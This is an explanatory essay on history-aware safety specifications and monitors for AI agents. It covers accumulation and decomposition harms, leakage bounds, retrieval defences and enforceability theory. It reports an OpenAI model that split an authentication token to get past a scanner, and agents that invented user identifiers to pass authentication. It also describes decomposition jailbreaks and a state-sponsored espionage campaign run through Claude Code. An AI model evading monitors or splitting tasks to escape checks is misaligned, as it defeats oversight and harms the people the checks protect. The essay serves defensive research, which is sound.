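# Safety specifications that track an AI agent's history to catch cumulative harm

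## Judging an action alone and judging it with its history

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email, querying a database or paying a bill, and that chooses these steps itself to reach a goal a person has given it. A safety specification states precisely what the agent may and may not do. The simplest specifications consist of rules that allow or forbid each proposed action on its own. A stateful specification, also called a trajectory-level specification, also takes the agent's earlier actions into account. This history matters because a series of steps can do harm even when each step is acceptable. For instance, an agent could move a large sum out of a bank account in small payments.

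### How an agent acts, and where a rule can stop it

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Google for checking what agents do, describes how an agent usually works. The language model has tools, which are functions that either fetch information (read an email) or change something in the world (execute a bank transfer). An ordinary program, the harness, runs a loop around the model. At each turn, it gives the model the user's task and the record of earlier tool calls with their results. The model answers with the next tool call or declares the task finished. If the model makes a call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record, and starts the next turn.

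That growing record is the agent's history. The model has access to it when choosing each step, but many of the rules that check the step use only the proposed call.

Agents go wrong in two main ways. An attacker can take over an agent's next steps by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads (prompt injection). An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by misreading a result or improvising a way around an obstacle that its user would never have approved. In both cases the damage happens when a tool call runs, so the natural time to check a call is after the model proposes it and before it runs. A monitor is a program that reads the history as it grows and reports whether the agent has broken the specification. A gate is a monitor that must allow each action before it takes effect. Commercial gates exist, such as the one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which intercepts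 every agent action that goes through its AgentCore gateway and evaluates it outside the agent's code.

### From guaranteed safety to a gate on the actions that matter

The most ambitious version of this idea is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. For an agent that pays bills, the world model would cover how a transfer order affects balances and the people who depend on them, and the specification would rule out the bad outcomes.

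"Relative to the world model" is an important limit in that definition. A proof does not cover effects that the model leaves out, and nobody has a mathematical model of everything that an agent with an email account might bring about. In early 2024 ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, published a programme thesis that aimed to build consensus for deploying powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeeper" frameworks. It has since revised that thesis. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current programme has £59m in funding and aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical cyber and physical systems.

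A narrower approach is to formally check only the actions with serious consequences and leave the agent itself unverified. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, develop a version that verifies the software layer between the model and the world. They treat the model as a procedure that may return any action whose type is on a fixed list, and they prove that the layer emits only effects that comply with the policy, whatever the model returns. The proof still holds if the model is replaced, because it doesn't assume that the model behaves well. The failures they consider include irreversible financial actions, destructive file operations and the theft of model weights.

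Their guarantee assumes that every outside effect the agent can cause must pass through the checked layer, a condition they call effect exclusivity. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that depends on the meaning of words, such as whether an email is truthful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, defends such partial coverage, arguing that securing only what people can formally define still substantially reduces the ways an agent could exploit a system. That seems right for payments, where the amount and the recipient are plain data.

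A gate for serious actions needs a way to tell which actions are serious, though. The obvious tests, such as whether a payment is large or a command deletes anything, examine one action at a time. If thirty small payments can do what one large payment does, the gate has to count the small ones too, even when it has no reason to stop any of them.

### Two kinds of rule

A per-action rule is a function of two things, the proposed action *a* and the current situation *s*:

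*P*(*s*, *a*) → allow or block

The situation *s* covers facts that hold at that moment, such as who the user is, whether a human has approved the action, and what the account balance is. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for access rules. Only the user John may process refunds, and only up to $500. The rule tests only the username and the amount in the call. (The written requirement is "$500 or less", but the code tests for less than 500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500.) Another AWS sample lets users with the right permission transfer amounts below $10,000. Neither rule has a term for earlier refunds or transfers.

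A stateful specification takes the whole history *h* in place of the current situation:

*S*(*h*, *a*) → allow or block

Here *h* is the ordered list of the agent's past actions and their results. Tiffany and colleagues express the same idea using sequences. They append the proposed call to the calls already made, and permit it only if the longer sequence could still be the beginning of an acceptable one. Their example is a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent her money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. Fixed limits on recipient and amount do not help, because nobody knows the right values until the agent has read the transaction list. A stateful rule can require the agent to fetch the transactions first, and then to pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

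The order and contents of an agent's history can matter as well as its totals. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes the related point that a call that sends an email is not malicious in itself, and that the verdict may depend on which earlier messages and tool results influenced the call.

Every per-action rule is a special case of a stateful specification, one that gives the same verdict for any two histories that end in the same situation. Anyone who switches to stateful specifications can therefore still write every per-action rule.

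The reverse is less clear, because the "situation" can include a record of the past. If the state records enough, any stateful rule can be written as a per-action one. For example, a rule that an agent may send at most $5,000 in a session can be written over the history, by adding up all earlier transfers and comparing the sum with the limit. But if the world model already has a variable *T* for the amount sent so far, the rule becomes "allow a transfer of *x* if *T* + *x* is at most 5,000", which has exactly the form *P*(*s*, *a*). Each of Moon and Varshney's policies likewise concerns a single step, with the state before it, the action, the resulting event and the state after it, but the state in their worked example includes a recorded trace of the run.

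In practice, the two differ in where the total comes from. A bank balance exists whether or not anyone is watching the agent, but the sum the agent has sent since this morning exists only if a program keeps it, updates it after each completed transfer and determines when to reset it to zero. The information such a program keeps about the history is the monitor state, and a rule that needs it is stateful regardless of how the rule is worded.

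A total read from the current state and one computed from the agent's history are also poor substitutes for each other, because the state reflects other people's actions as well as the agent's. Suppose an account holds $30,000, and a per-action rule blocks any transfer that would take the balance below $25,000. An agent that sends $900 at a time can make five transfers before the rule blocks the sixth, just as it could under a $5,000 session limit. If a customer pays in $9,000 after the fifth transfer, the agent can make ten more. If instead a $5,000 rent payment leaves the account before the agent starts, the agent cannot make any.

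A guard can apply a stateful rule without storing its own notes on the past. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes an earlier guard that rereads the full conversation whenever the agent proposes a change to a record, but does not separately track the task's progress. The guard's rule is still stateful because the verdict depends on what happened earlier, and the transcript serves as its monitor state.

### Thirty transfers of $900

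Suppose a company lets an agent pay its bills but requires a human to approve any transfer above $1,000. The agent makes thirty transfers of $900, and $27,000 leaves the account without anyone's approval. The rule limits the size of each transfer but not the number of transfers, so it doesn't limit the total. This is accumulation, harm that grows by small permitted amounts. A related problem is decomposition, where someone splits a forbidden task into permitted parts.

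This can happen even without a malicious user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a case from internal use of a model built to work unattended for long periods. A scanner had blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token. To solve the problem it had been given, the model split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them at run time, so that the whole string never passed through the scanner. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and can halt the session. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions in replays of a small set of earlier incidents, but gives no figure.

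Research systems have mostly stayed closer to judging each step alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that monitors running alongside the agent are the most mature form of enforcement, but that their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In one of those studies, on agents that handle customer transactions, the checks blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The tasks outside that 5% include ones that simply failed as well as ones that did harm, and the finding comes from a single study. Still, it shows that a high rate of blocked actions is weak evidence about how whole tasks turn out.

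For the company's payments the remedy looks easy: add a budget, an upper limit on a running total. With a budget of $5,000 per session, five transfers bring the total to $4,500, and the sixth would bring it to $5,400, so the gate stops it. (An agent that adapts could still send a last $500. The budget guarantees $5,000, not $4,500.)

But if the counter resets to zero with each new session, the agent can send $4,500 in each of six sessions, and the full $27,000 is gone again. The company can attach the budget to the account, so that the total carries over between sessions and the first transfer of the second session fails. Whoever is behind the transfers can then open six accounts and send $4,500 from each, keeping every account within its budget. To stop this, the service has to add up the transfers from all six accounts. It can do that only if it can tell that the accounts belong together,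 and people who spread their requests over several identities try to hide that connection.

The example has used four spans of history: the step, the session, the account and the group of accounts. The span determines which activity the monitor adds up before it decides. The accumulation unit is all the activity that shares one total. The table shows how much money leaves when the agent sends only $900 transfers and the $1,000 approval rule always applies.

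| Span of the rule | Thirty transfers in one session | Six sessions, one account | Six accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: no budget | $27,000 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Session: $5,000 budget | $4,500 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| Account: $5,000 budget | $4,500 | $4,500 | $27,000 |
| Group of accounts: $5,000 budget, all six recognised | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |

If a budget *B* applies to each unit separately, as in the table, *n* units can together move up to *n* × *B*, so moving a total *M* takes *M*/*B* units, rounded up. Moving $27,000 under a $5,000 budget takes six. A lower budget raises the number of units needed but doesn't prevent the split, and how much protection it gives depends on how hard it is to get another unit. Starting a new session usually takes no effort, a new email address takes a minute, and a new bank account takes identity papers and some days.

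Wider spans also catch more people who have done nothing wrong. If a firm pays six contractors $900 each on a Friday afternoon, $5,400 in total, a session budget falsely blocks the sixth payment. An account budget also counts last week's payments. It has to cover a limited period, such as a month, or it would eventually block every customer, but an agent can wait for the period to end. A group budget can block one person because of what another did if the service has wrongly grouped them, and the service must keep and compare records about account holders to group them at all. How much more harm does each wider span stop, and how much does it add to stored history, false blocks and loss of privacy?

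## How permitted steps add up to harm

How much a longer history helps a monitor depends on how the steps combine into harm. An agent may complete a set of pieces that are harmful together, push a running total past a limit, or do two things in the wrong order. The monitor needs a different record of the past for each of these, and if it keeps the wrong one, it can miss the harm however far back it looks.

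### Sets, sums and orders

In decomposition, harm occurs once the agent has produced every piece in a set *C* = {*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ}. Let *G*(*h*) be the set of pieces the agent has produced in the history *h*. The history is harmful once *G*(*h*) contains all of *C*. Suppose a school's writing assistant may help with any part of an essay but may not write a whole one. A pupil asks for an introduction, then for three arguments on separate days, then for a conclusion. The rules permit each request, but the five answers together make up a whole essay, which the assistant may not write.

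To detect this, the monitor needs at least one bit (a yes-or-no flag) for each piece of the essay. A counter isn't enough, because five introductions would count the same as five different pieces. The monitor can't drop any of the flags either. If one pupil lacks only the conclusion and another lacks only the introduction, they must get different verdicts when they both ask for a conclusion, because it would complete only the first pupil's essay.

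Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a detector for misuse spread over many sessions. It keeps a record for each user, with one bit for each harmful capability on a list. The record can be this small only because experts wrote the list in advance. A bit switches on when any session produces that capability and never switches off, so repeated or harmless sessions don't change the record. The detector flags a user whose bits cover a chosen fraction of the components of any attack.

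A harmful goal can become achievable before the last request, since an attacker may be able to do without some pieces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a test collection for monitors, includes 582 harmful goals, each split into three to thirteen sub-requests (median seven), and marks the sub-request at which each goal becomes achievable.

In accumulation, each action *a* contributes an amount *w*(*a*), and the history is harmful once the sum of these amounts exceeds a limit *B*. The thirty transfers of $900 are an example. The only state needed to detect the harm is the running total, because it doesn't matter which transfers produced it.

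Some limits look like sums but need more memory to enforce. Suppose a library's copying agent may copy at most 30 pages of any book for each reader. If a reader asks for page 12 thirty-one times, a simple counter reaches 31, though the reader has copies of only one page. To apply the limit properly, the monitor must keep a list of the pages the agent has already copied for each reader.

Order-dependent harm occurs when the same actions are safe in one order and unsafe in another. For example, an agent can safely copy a folder to a backup drive and then empty the folder, but if it empties the folder first, it destroys the files. To catch this, a monitor needs to store only one bit, which records whether a backup exists that is newer than the last change. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) gives a banking example in which an agent is allowed to read a customer's transactions and to send email.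 Only an email sent after the agent reads the transactions could reveal them. A monitor can set a flag when the agent reads them and check it before each outgoing email, but it will also block harmless emails unless it can inspect their contents.

One can tell the structures apart by shuffling and repeating the steps. Shuffling a history can change the verdict when order matters, but it never changes whether a set is complete or the total of fixed amounts. Repeating one permitted payment will eventually push the total over its limit, but a set will never be completed by repeating one piece.

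Real runs mix these structures, often without an attacker. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes small errors that accumulate over long runs because each early mistake changes the situation in which the agent makes later decisions. The harm from each step then depends on the steps before it, so adding up fixed amounts can understate the damage. *SafetyDrift* (2026) starts with an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. Searching the customer records is a reasonable first step in that task. Its analysis found a sharp point of no return on the way to a violation in some kinds of task but not in others. In those tasks, a monitor that only alerts a human would have to raise the alarm before that point.

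Where the pieces end up also matters. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that make a series of changes that are unremarkable separately but together leave a security hole in a program. The pieces stay in the code, so a reviewer can inspect them together without any record of how they got there. Even so, Isak and Dressman report that automated reviewers in that study approved roughly one in four of the vulnerable changes. In the essay example, the pieces leave the service and only the pupil holds all five, so the service has to reconstruct the set from its own records.

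### Why this differs from a multi-turn jailbreak

A jailbreak gets a model to produce something it is supposed to refuse. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with innocent questions and escalates until the model gives the forbidden answer. The earlier turns help the attacker, but the answer is itself forbidden, so a good enough per-action rule on the model's output would catch it. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* about payload splitting, in which the attacker cuts up a harmful phrase so that an input filter misses it. The resulting answer is still forbidden, so an output filter can block it.

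By this test, what the OpenAI model did when it split an authentication token to get past a scanner was closer to payload splitting than to decomposition, because using the token was already forbidden and a scanner placed where the fragments rejoined could have stopped the attempt by itself.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets four conditions for a valid decomposition. The whole task must be harmful, it must need several dependent steps, each step must be harmless in isolation, and the whole task must be too hard for a weak model with no safety training. Without the last condition, an attacker could use the weak model for the whole task and would have no reason to split it.

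The researchers built 253 such tasks and gave them to seven agents, once whole and once in pieces, clearing the conversation between pieces. Six of the agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, those six refused at least one piece of only 5.5% to 17% of the tasks. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the tasks when whole and 43% to 68% when split, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out the work. The seventh agent refused few tasks even when they were whole.

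Some tasks included a piece that looked harmful on its own. Three guard models, which are trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, judged about 97% of the pieces harmless when they saw each piece alone. A task had six pieces on average, so if the other 3% were spread randomly across tasks, about one task in six contained a piece that a per-action check might have caught. These tasks are too few to explain the drop in refusals.

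Isak and Dressman split two harmful tasks into pieces and varied only how the pieces arrived. Across nine models, attackers obtained at least half of the harmful capability in 18.7% of runs when all the pieces came in one prompt, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Refusals fell across these three conditions, which fits the explanation that models refuse more when they have the whole plan in context. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

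### Information leaked across permitted answers

Glukhov and colleagues treat decomposition as a problem of information and distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to become more confident of a forbidden answer, and can gain a little from each permitted reply.

They measure that gain as follows. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before asking anything, and *p*₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

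*p*₁ × log(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

If an attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98 (with natural logarithms). A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still almost certainly doesn't know the answer.

In one experiment, a small attacking model put harmless sub-questions to a larger model behind a safety filter, then answered multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard automated jailbreak, and the filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. Average leakage in chemistry was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the jailbreak, a difference that could be due to chance. Picking the right option in a test is also much easier than carrying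 out a dangerous procedure.

Under this measure, if each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers given in separate sessions leak at most *k*ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. The service can therefore add up leakage instead of listing in advance the pieces that could combine to cause harm. But it has to bound what each answer could reveal to attackers, and it can only guess what they already know.

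Glukhov and colleagues propose a defence that restricts harmless users as well as harmful ones. It returns the real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank, where *t* is ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Suppose that maximum is 1 and the limit on total leakage is also 1, over up to ten questions. Ignoring the dependence term, ε must be 0.1, so *t* is 0.1 and users get a blank nine times out of ten wherever the defence applies. Blanks are this frequent because the defence keeps no record of earlier questions, so it must treat every question as one of ten, even when a harmless user asks only one.

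### A weak model with a strong helper

The pieces can come from different services. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) considers an attacker who can use several models and choose which one gets each request. A strong model refuses harmful requests, while a weak model accepts them but carries them out poorly. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of the work to the strong model and the easy, harmful part to the weak one.

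One test measured how often models could produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never did so alone. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases when asked outright and 3.3% when it did both parts of the work itself. Together, the two models succeeded in 43%. The gain was smaller with other weak models. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31% with the same helper. The problems were synthetic, GPT-4 judged the results, and all these models are now outdated. The argument doesn't depend on these models, though. Jones and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned strong model could help in this way without ever producing a malicious output.

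This is a problem for a stateful specification, because the harmful step happens where the strong model's provider has no monitor, so it won't appear in the provider's history no matter how long that history is. The provider could refuse to supply the harmless pieces, but then people who need them for ordinary work couldn't get them either. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to training. They found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

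### Does a better model leak more?

If strong models give better answers to harmless questions, progress in AI might make decomposition more dangerous even if refusals improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that connects the two.

In their setting an attacker asks *k* permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. The deployed risk is the probability that the combination is forbidden when the answers come from the deployed model. The reference risk is the same probability when the answers come from the reference distribution, the range of answers implicit in the training data, which a model of unlimited size would reproduce after training on unlimited data. The theorem states that

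|deployed risk − reference risk| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2)

Δ is the model's excess loss on the permitted questions. A language model's loss is higher when it assigns lower probability to the reference answers. Some loss is unavoidable because a question can have many good answers, and Δ is the rest. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Over *k* separately sampled answers, the divergences add up to *k*Δ, and combining the answers can't increase that total. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of *D* changes the probability of any outcome, including a forbidden one, by at most √(*D*/2).

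With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the two risks differ by at most √0.05, or about 22 percentage points. If the reference risk is 60%, the deployed risk is between 38% and 82%. As Δ shrinks, this range narrows around 60%.

The theorem doesn't imply that risk rises with scale. If the training data contain no material for a forbidden result, the reference risk is near zero, and a better model's risk gets closer to zero. A model whose risk is above the reference could also become safer as it improves. Refusals count as departures from the reference answers, so developers can use safety training to keep Δ high deliberately.

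The bound is also loose in practice. It becomes uninformative once *k*Δ reaches 2, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Δ is measured over a whole answer, so an excess of 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word) over 200 tokens gives Δ = 2, which makes the bound uninformative for even a single question. The bound is more useful for explaining how the risk could carry over than for calculating it.

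Liao and colleagues tested that account in two ways. In the first, they took 100 how-to instructions, had a model break them into supporting facts, and trained small models on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. Wider models gave the missing instructions a higher probability. It is hard to tell how much the facts contributed, because the comparison group was a second set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the text. A comparison group whose facts were left out would have been more informative.

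The second test used 600 harmful goals and eight deployed models. The same model, with its refusals removed, always split the goal into five neutral questions and combined the answers, so only the model answering the questions changed. Four language models then judged which of two combined results gave more practical help towards the goal. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, results that used larger models' answers tended to be judged more helpful.

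Refusals limited harm less than one might expect. The eight models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model refused outright more often than its 1-billion-parameter model (5.4% against 1.9%) but still gave more harmful help. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of partial refusals, at 19%, but its partial answers gave enough help that the combined results were still competitive with those of the other models. DeepSeek refused 11% of questions outright and did comparatively little harm, which suggests that a flat refusal protects better than a hedged answer. Some pairs of judges agreed poorly, and their judgments were relative, so they indicate which models helped more but not whether any model helped enough to matter.

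### Finding the pieces without a list

Liao and colleagues' retrieval defence doesn't need anyone to list the pieces beforehand. The service keeps a bank of past queries. For each new query, a small model called an encoder finds the *K* past queries most likely to serve the same goal, and a guard model judges all the queries together. Ordinary search does this badly because it looks for similar wording. Someone building a robot might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, but those questions share few words. Liao and colleagues therefore trained their encoder on pairs of questions that came from the same goal.

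On reworded queries, the encoder's ten best matches contained 65% of the other pieces of the same task, compared with 59% for a general-purpose encoder more than 25 times its size. An 8-billion-parameter guard model caught 52% of the harmful cases when given one retrieved query. When given five, it caught 74%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. A larger guard model caught 59%, with a slightly higher share of its alarms correct.

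Better retrieval alone wouldn't close the remaining gap. When the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter guard five randomly chosen pieces, all from the same task, it still caught only 77%. Most of its misses occurred either because it misjudged the pieces or because five were too few to reveal the goal.

The 91% also depends on how common harmful queries are. If half of the test queries were harmful, the guard's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one query in a thousand were harmful, only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Ordinary queries may be easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test, but the defence looks better suited to choosing cases for review than to blocking people automatically.

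In another test, the researchers mixed the pieces into 50,000 real user queries, and the encoder's top match came from the right task about 96% of the time. When they added five similar queries from other tasks for each piece, the figure fell to 77%, so similar queries reduced accuracy far more than the large number of queries did. In the hardest version, which added more competing tasks, the encoders put a correct match first for 88% to 96% of harmless pieces but for only 51% to 62% of harmful ones. Liao and colleagues describe the method as a tool for monitoring and triage, and note that attackers could evade it by spreading pieces over several accounts or by adding unrelated queries.

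### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case is a spying operation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, an agent for programming, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks that appeared legitimate in isolation and passed them to separate instances of Claude, each of which saw only its own task. The software also tracked the attack's progress and combined results from different sessions.

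Splitting the work wasn't enough, so the operators also lied about its purpose. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and Anthropic describes this role-play as the key. Some of the tasks, such as trying out stolen passwords on other systems, are acceptable only with the owner's permission, so a per-action rule that could verify permission would have stopped them.

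Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, which is some evidence for monitoring activity over time. It doesn't say what kind of monitor detected the attack or how many harmful steps came first. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them. This description comes from Anthropic alone and covers only what the group did with Claude.

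### When the structure is clear but the verdict isn't

Suppose a teacher uses the school's writing assistant to prepare a model essay for her class. If she asks for the same five pieces as the pupil in the same words, their histories are identical, and a stateful specification that looks only at requests and answers must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it needs information from outside the history, such as which of them is a teacher. The espionage group gave false information of this kind.

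*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) similarly argues that even a better classifier can't tell an attacker from harmless users by a single request when they all ask for the same piece. Tracking earlier requests helps to the extent that harmless users seldom collect the whole set. If only an attacker would want the pieces together, the monitor can wait until the set is nearly complete and flag almost no harmless users. But even a complete set is weak evidence of an attack when the combination is common, as with the robot builder's questions. A detector like Magnet can flag users at a smaller fraction of the set, which catches attackers earlier but also flags more people who would never have completed it.

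A different difficulty arises when cumulative harm has no natural threshold. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes harm that develops through many uses and decisions, with no single event that makes the process apparent. An assistant that picks a person's daily news could, for instance, leave out slightly more each week of what that person disagrees with. After two years the person may have a badly distorted view of the world, even though the harm didn't begin in any particular week.

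A monitor could still add up the omissions and stop the agent at some limit *B*. Somebody has to choose *B*, much as a government chooses a speed limit, and the last omission allowed will be hardly better than the first one blocked. The rule can still be useful, but having to choose a limit makes it harder to check. Anyone can see whether five pieces make an essay, but nobody can tell by observation that the limit on omissions should have been 40 and not 60. The history may also lack the right data, because a log of the agent's actions shows only the articles it delivered. To count the omissions, the monitor would also need a record of every article the agent could have chosen.

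## What a monitor with memory can enforce, and how much it must remember

A rule can set an exact limit and still be impossible for any monitor to enforce. A monitor has a record of what the agent has done so far and the action it proposes next, but not of what the agent will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Between 1985 and 2005, computer scientists worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce on an ordinary program. Their theorems also apply to AI agents because they don't depend on how the program chooses its actions.

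### Violations that nothing can repair

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined a safety property as a rule whose every violation has a bad prefix. A prefix is the part of a run up to some point, and it is bad if no continuation can repair it. Write σ for a run and σᵢ for its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if, for every σ that breaks it, there is some *i* such that

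σᵢ followed by β breaks the rule, for every continuation β.

The term "safety property" covers more than safety in the everyday sense. For example, "first come, first served" is a safety property, because once a clerk has served someone out of turn, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

A $5,000 limit on transfers is also a safety property. Its bad prefix ends with the transfer that takes the total above $5,000. For the ban on writing a pupil's whole essay, the bad prefix ends when the agent writes the last missing piece. But a small change in a rule's wording can remove the bad prefix. Suppose the rule instead limits the agent's total at the end of the day to $5,000, net of refunds. An agent that has sent $5,400 by noon can still comply, because a $400 refund in the afternoon would bring the total back to $5,000.

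Alpern and Schneider contrast safety properties with liveness properties, which are rules the agent can still satisfy whatever it has done so far, such as "eventually tell the customer the outcome". They proved that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the rule "check the customer's identity, then close the account" combines the safety property of never closing the account without the check with the liveness property of eventually closing it. A monitor can enforce the safety property by blocking an unchecked closure, but enforcing the liveness property requires something that makes the agent act.

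### What a monitor can do by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the rule. It proves that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can observe only the current run, so any rule it enforces must judge each run by itself. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor may let a run reach a point only if stopping there is acceptable. The monitor must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Basin et al. (2012) note that this class includes rules that decide what a program may open based on what it has opened before.

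A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it must be able to prevent the step that violates them. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds" has a bad prefix, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) builds this distinction into a rule language for the kernel, the core of Linux. The kernel can block some events before they happen but can only observe others afterwards. The language's compiler rejects any rule that requires blocking an event the kernel can only observe.

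In one of Galletta's examples, a process attacks by reading a login key, connecting to another machine and then running a command. Many legitimate services do each of these things. The monitor sets one flag when the process reads the key and another if it then connects to a machine's remote-login port. If the process tries to run a command after that, the monitor kills it.

Schneider's result also implies that two monitors running together enforce both of their rules, so a company can add rules one at a time. Each added rule can only reduce what the agent may do. A monitor that blocks every action enforces any rule that only forbids actions, so proving that a monitor enforces such a rule doesn't show that the agent can still do its job.

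### A rule as an automaton

Schneider writes rules as security automata. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each allowed combination of state and action. If the table has no entry for an action in the current state, the monitor stops it.

A per-action rule is an automaton with one state. Each action either leads back to that state or has no entry, so the verdict on an action is the same whatever came before it. (Facts about the current situation, such as an account balance, count here as part of the action.)

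The rule "no external message after reading confidential data unless approved" needs three states. Its wording leaves two details open, so suppose that an approval covers one message and only data the agent had already read when the human approved the message. The agent starts in the state Clean. Actions not in the table don't change the state.

| State | Agent reads confidential data | Human approves a message | Agent sends an external message |
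|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Restricted | Clean | Clean |
| Restricted | Restricted | Approved | No entry: block |
| Approved | Restricted | Approved | Restricted |

For example, an agent reads a salary file, which moves the monitor's state from Clean to Restricted. Approval from the agent's manager moves the state to Approved, and the monitor allows the agent to send a message to the accountant. The state then returns to Restricted, so a second message would need a second approval.

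Now suppose the manager approves before the agent has any salary data to reveal, and the agent then reads the file and sends the same message. The approval leaves the state at Clean and reading the file moves it to Restricted, so the monitor blocks the message.

The automaton can catch only what its definition of "sends an external message" covers. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send data, some of them obscure, and that the definition must include them all. An agent might also send data through a calendar invitation, or by opening a web address that contains the data.

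In Schneider's basic design, the monitor ends the run when it reaches a missing entry. A gate for an AI agent can instead return an error, keep the state at Restricted, and let the agent try something else. Schneider also considers this option and finds that it doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

### Monitors that edit the run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, compared monitors with different powers. All of them can halt a program. Suppression automata can also drop single actions, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both. In their account, a good monitor must always produce output that obeys the rule, and must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeys it.

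Their example of insertion is the San Francisco cable car, where a passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. If someone boards without having shown one, a monitor that can only halt must either let her ride, which breaks the rule if she never shows a ticket, or stop her, though she may have been about to show it. A monitor that can insert actions has her show the ticket to the driver first. Showing it again later is redundant but harmless.

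These extra powers help less when the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run before it considers the next. Ligatti and colleagues proved that if the program might attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, however it edits. Once it has altered a run that looked bad, it can't output the original, even if later actions would have made that run valid.

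A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows how to build such a monitor, called an edit automaton, for any reasonable "infinite renewal" property. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. These properties include every safety property and some requirements to act. Suppose an agent must record every order it places in the company's accounts. The monitor can hold each order until the agent makes the entry and then release both, so no order goes out unrecorded.

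AI agents often can't work this way, because the model reads the result of each call before choosing the next. If the gate holds the order, the agent has no order number to enter in the accounts. Ligatti and colleagues noted in 2003 that keeping pace is usually the right requirement for interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they can continue. Holding is more practical for actions whose results the agent doesn't need, such as sending an email.

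Insertion can be useful even for a plain safety property. If an agent tries to empty a folder that has no fresh backup, a gate that can insert actions can make the backup and then let the agent continue. Halting the agent would protect the files equally well but leave the task undone. The gate can insert only actions it is able to carry out, so it can't make the backup if it lacks the password for the backup service.

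### Duties to act, and rules that compare runs

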